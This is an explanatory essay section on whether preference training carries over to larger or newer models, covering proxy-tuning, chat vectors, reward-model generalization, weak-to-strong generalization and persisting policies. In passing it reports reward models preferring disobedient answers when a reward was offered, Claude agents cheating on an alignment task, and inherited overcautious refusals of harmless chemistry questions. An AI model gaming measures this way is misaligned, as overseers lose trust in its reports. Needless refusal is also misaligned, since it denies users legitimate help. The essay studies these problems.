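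OpenAI plans to investigate what made GPT-6.1 worse. It could compare versions of the model from before and after the training that made it more persistent, testing them on identical tasks and on harmful requests in conversation. If only the behavior with tools got worse, reward for finishing tasks would be the most likely cause. If the model also refused fewer harmful requests in conversation, the damage would be more general.

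## A small model's preference training applied to a larger model

To build a larger model, developers normally pretrain a new base model and then repeat the preference training on it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) that every new version needs this expensive step. Meta, for example, made separate chat versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A larger model therefore usually has its extra abilities before its own preference training begins, so they don't count as skills gained after that training.

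This greatly weakens the argument about scale but doesn't eliminate it, because developers can reuse human comparisons, reward models and written policies from the previous generation, and these may not suit a more capable model. Some researchers have also applied a small model's preference training to a large base model, which tests more directly whether the training covers abilities the small model lacked.

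### Adding a change in probabilities

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined three models: a large base model, a small base model and the chat model made from the small one. At each step of an answer, all three assign a probability to every possible next token. The method, called emulated fine-tuning, adds the small model's change to the large model's log-probabilities:

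$$\log \tilde\pi(y_t) = \log \pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t) + \big[\log \pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{chat}}(y_t) - \log \pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)\big] - \log Z_t.$$

Every probability here depends on the prompt and the answer so far, and $Z_t$ makes the results add up to 1. The chat vector does something similar with weights, but it needs models of the same size, whereas this method needs only a shared vocabulary.

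The justification comes from the reweighting formula for preference training, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranging it gives

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

The left side is the change that training made, and the right side is the reward plus a constant for each prompt. If the small model had reached the ideal solution, adding its change to the large model would give exactly what ideal training of the large model would produce with the same reward and the same $\beta$. Real training falls short of the ideal, so the change also reflects whatever the small model failed to learn. The method is also approximate because Mitchell and colleagues normalize one token at a time, since normalizing over all possible answers would take far too long.

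Suppose that a model can respond to a harmful request only by refusing or by answering. The large base model refuses with probability 0.2, and preference training raised the small model's probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.9. The training therefore multiplied the weight of refusing by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and the weight of answering by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Applied to the large model, these factors give

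$$\frac{0.2 \times 1.8}{0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.69.$$

The combination refuses less often than the small chat model because the large base model was less inclined to refuse in the first place.

Suppose the request is in a cipher that the large model can read and the small one can't. Preference training didn't change the small model's probabilities for this request, so both factors are 1 and the combination still refuses with probability 0.2. The large model may also answer competently, which the small one could not.

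### Results on toxicity, truthfulness and helpfulness

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues used the same formula, which they call proxy-tuning, to apply the preference training of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-chat to larger LLaMA-2 base models. The table shows the results for the largest model. The toxicity test prompts the model with a list of hateful statements, which it should not continue.

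| Model | Toxic answers (ToxiGen) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Accuracy on arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 0.0% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 23.0% |
| 70B base | 67.4% | 53.9% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 70B base with the 7B change | 0.0% | 85.1% | 88.0% | 32.0% |
| 70B chat | 0.0% | 79.6% | 90.4% | 51.8% |

Liu and colleagues calculated that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over their tests. The proxy-tuned model matched the 70B chat model on toxicity and nearly matched it on open-ended instructions, but closed only about half of the gap in arithmetic. In this experiment, good conduct carried over to the larger model more fully than the ability to use its skills.

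TruthfulQA comes closest to testing whether the small model's training covers knowledge that the small model lacked. The combined model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the 70B chat model and 60.0% for the 70B base model. In a similar analysis of the 13B model, the words that gained most from proxy-tuning included words in phrases such as "is a common myth." The tendency to question misleading premises seems to have come from the small model's training, and the facts from the large model. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the combined model scored 59.2%, below the 70B chat model's 68.3%, so its advantage over direct training depends on the question format.

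Mitchell and colleagues found a similar division in the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. Adding a small model's change to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small chat model and the large one. Adding a large model's change to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. The larger models had evidently learned something about being helpful that the small ones had not, which wouldn't happen if training had given both sizes the ideal result for the same reward. GPT-4, which graded the answers, agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, though it was usually right when the researchers checked the disagreements themselves.

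For harmlessness, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of the 7B LLaMA-2 base model, one to be helpful and one to be harmless. They then mixed the two changes in different proportions:

$$r_\lambda = \lambda\, r_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Applying the mixture to the 70B base model instead of the 7B one gave more helpful answers for the same share of harmful ones. At least on these prompts, the larger model's added ability did not have to lead to more harmful answers.

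### How far this is evidence of coverage

The small models' preference training could not have exercised abilities that only the 70B model had. On the wide reading of the argument's third premise, that training should not have affected how the 70B model used those abilities. The TruthfulQA results are evidence against that reading, but only for the habit of questioning false claims.

The results for toxicity and harm are weaker evidence. The 7B chat model gave no toxic answers in Liu and colleagues' test, so it could handle all of those prompts. A harder test would use harmful requests that the large model understands and the small one does not, like the request written in a cipher. Neither study included such a test, so neither shows whether preference training covers the dangerous abilities that come with scale.

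Making the small model's change stronger would not fix such a failure, because if the small model doesn't understand the request, there is no change to strengthen. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the change by a factor $\alpha$. In the example with two responses, preference training makes the odds of refusal nine times higher, so $\alpha = 2$ makes them 81 times higher and raises the refusal rate from 69% to 95%. In their tests on TruthfulQA, a stronger change made answers more truthful, but beyond $\alpha = 0.4$ the answers became less informative, perhaps because the model declined more questions.

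A preference-trained model that becomes more capable could do better or worse than these combinations. In a combination, the added change reflects only the small model's ability to recognize harm, even if the large model can recognize more. In a single model, refusals can draw on representations that improve with training, so the value of $h$ in $\sigma(a\,h + b\,s - c)$ can rise. But further training can also erode a single model's preference training, which the combination avoids because nobody trains the small chat model any further.

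The small model also processes the answer as the large model writes it. If the large model starts to explain a deciphered request in plain English, the small model may detect the harm and shift the next tokens toward a refusal. It can't do this if the answer stays in cipher. This difference would follow from Pope's argument about protein design.

### Old updates on newer base models

Developers could also avoid repeating preference training by moving the change in weights from an old model to a new one. Lin and colleagues computed this change, called the chat vector, for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model of the same size.

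| Model | Following precise instructions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 chat | 76.6% | 81.1% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4% | 56.6% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 update | 83.3% | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 80.5% | 86.5% | 50.3% |

The old update made the new base model slightly better at following instructions than Meta's own chat version of it, but only about as good at competition mathematics as the old chat model. Lin and colleagues also added the 3.1 update to the 3.0 base model, whose score in competition mathematics rose from 17.3% to 44.7%. Most of the newer chat model's advantage in mathematics came from what Meta did after pretraining. Such an update includes all of that later training, not just preference training, so it is weak evidence of what preference training alone contributes.

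The method failed when the base model had changed too much. Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as successive versions and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school mathematics before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the previous checkpoint raised its score to 77.1%, higher than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. Adding the changes from the earliest checkpoint instead lowered its score to 19.6%. Transfer worked best when the two models' weights could be averaged in any proportion without producing a much worse model.

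None of these tests measured refusals. If an old update stopped a new model from refusing, a developer would need to check whether it had also damaged ordinary skills, as another update did in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning the damaged model on the mathematics examples brought its score to 78.6%, so an update that fails on its own can still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning.

### Reward models that judge unfamiliar skills

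Repeating preference training on a larger model avoids these problems, but the new training is only as good as the reward. A reward model may have to judge answers in areas its training data did not cover. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tested this with 69 pairs of datasets. They trained a reward model to choose the better of two answers in one dataset, then tested it on the other. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same model reached after training on the second dataset:

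$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the old task}}{\text{accuracy after training on the new task}}.$$

This separates a failure to generalize from a lack of ability, because a model that knows no Spanish will judge Spanish answers badly whatever preference training it has had.

The reward models, based on LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, did surprisingly well when the researchers changed only the subject, difficulty or format. After training on Python programming, the model judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy, or 87% elicitation. Random guessing would give about 52% elicitation, so the result is further from perfect than it sounds, but it is still strong transfer between very different skills. Elicitation was 96% when the model was trained on ordinary Python and tested on a version with altered rules.

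Other tests examined what the reward model had learned to prefer. In one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, but not in all capitals, even though writing in all capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer when the prompt offered a reward for it. They also preferred accurate answers when the user had asked for wrong ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

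Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. Across all tests, the main reward model was right 66% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time with a much simpler rule: prefer the answer to which the base model assigns a higher probability. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model this rule, but they found only weak evidence for it. They also suggest that reward models more easily learn features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable character. The preference that was stronger at the start would then dominate, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of policies.

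Larger reward models generalized better across changes of subject and difficulty, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose the wrong preference. The training did carry over to new skills, but the preference the models had learned only resembles the intended one, and larger models applied it more widely. A developer who checked only ordinary questions in new subjects would conclude that the training had worked.

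Methods that read the answer from the model's internal representations did somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even the best of them was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs. Across the 69 pairs, the 7B model's accuracy correlated with the 30B model's at 0.90, so a developer may be able to find some of these failures at low cost by testing a small model before training the large one. The models were all within a factor of ten in size, though, and accuracy might be less predictable across a much larger difference.

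### Weak labels for a stronger model

Clymer and colleagues gave their reward models correct labels for the old task. When a model becomes more capable than its supervisors, some of the labels will be wrong as well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with base models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They then compared the large model with a copy trained on correct labels:

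$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}.$$

A value of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the poor labels did not reduce its performance. On 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues' explanation, which is the gate hypothesis in a different setting, is that the large model can already do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it should do.

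The large models did much worse on the task that matters most for preference training, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. As a hypothetical example, if the small model were right 60% of the time and the large one could reach 70%, training on the small model's labels would bring the large one to about 61%. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people unless researchers improve it.

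When the large model was much bigger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. It recovered 10 to 20 points more of the gap when the researchers first trained it to predict the next word in the chatbot answers, without labels showing which answers people preferred. Familiarity with the answers seems to help even when the preference labels are no better.

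The natural way to pass preferences from one generation of models to another would be to train a series of intermediate sizes, with each model labeling examples for the next. This helped on chess puzzles, where going directly from a small model to a much larger one had worked badly, but it made no difference on the preference task in preliminary experiments.

Burns and colleagues got better results on the language tasks by adding a training term that rewards the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict its supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Rewarding confidence makes sense when the supervisor is wrong about a fact, but it is riskier for values, because the same term can reward the model for overriding what the supervisor wants as well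 as for correcting the supervisor's mistakes.

The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it will be. A future model trained on human text will probably be good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them, while the large models in these experiments had no special practice at imitating smaller ones. Many of the tasks resemble material in the pretraining data, so the large models may have seen people do them well.

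Later work mostly agrees that much of the large model's success depends on what it already knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds, from theory and from hundreds of model checkpoints, that a strong model without suitable pretraining doesn't surpass its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the need to find out whether the strong model already knows the answer. The supervisor still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on how well the weak model generalizes and how accurate its confidence is, and *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) warns that training on weak answers can make a strong model less capable. One remedy is to use several weak supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution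 Shifts* (2025), the strong model learned how much weight to give each supervisor, and it usually gave the best one the most weight without being told which it was.

A much higher figure comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which copies of Claude looked for better training methods. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. The Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days. But Anthropic reports that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the task, and warns of methods that fit the measure too closely. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production, so the 97% is weak evidence of how well preferences would pass to a new generation of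 large models.

### Rules that outlast the models they were written for

Written policies also pass from one generation of models to the next, and they can last too long. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) argues that the behavior companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones, which may then follow rules poorly suited to their greater abilities. This risk of old rules persisting differs from Soares's worry that values will fail to keep up with capabilities. Companies don't intend their old rules to persist. OpenAI describes its written policy as covering models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways.

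Forethought gives several reasons why the old behavior might persist anyway. Developers train new models partly on text from old ones, and experiments suggest that such text can pass on a model's attitudes even after filtering. Many people in a company must agree to change a policy, and small edits seem safer than starting over. Users dislike changes in how a model behaves, and other companies build software that relies on its refusals. The public may also object if a company drops a well-known standard, and that pressure would help preserve good rules such as political impartiality.

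These pressures vary in strength. Forethought expects that developers can easily change a specific behavior by training against it once they notice it, but that general attitudes will be harder to shift quickly. Users' habits matter only for existing uses of models. The worst case would be a period of very rapid progress, in which each generation of models helps build the next within weeks and people under pressure keep the existing policy because they have no time to write another.

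The article is an argument rather than an experiment, and a written policy may persist without controlling what a new model does. One of the article's examples is that models rarely deal with outsiders on a user's behalf and behave inconsistently when they do. An agent running a vending machine may give a generous discount to anyone who asks nicely, or it may bargain very hard. The old training has left this behavior largely unsettled, so Forethought recommends that companies take particular care with the first standards they set for a new use. It also suggests preparing alternative policies, training data and tests in advance so that a company can change course quickly.

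Emulated fine-tuning illustrates how an old rule can persist where it no longer fits. Suppose a small model can't tell a harmless chemistry question from a dangerous one, and preference training raises its chance of refusing the harmless question from 10% to 60%, multiplying the odds of refusal by 13.5. A large base model that can tell them apart might refuse the harmless question only 5% of the time, but adding the small model's change raises that to about 42%. Coverage in the narrow sense is excellent, since the old training has a large effect on the new model. But that effect makes the new model worse, because the rule came from a model that couldn't tell the two questions apart.
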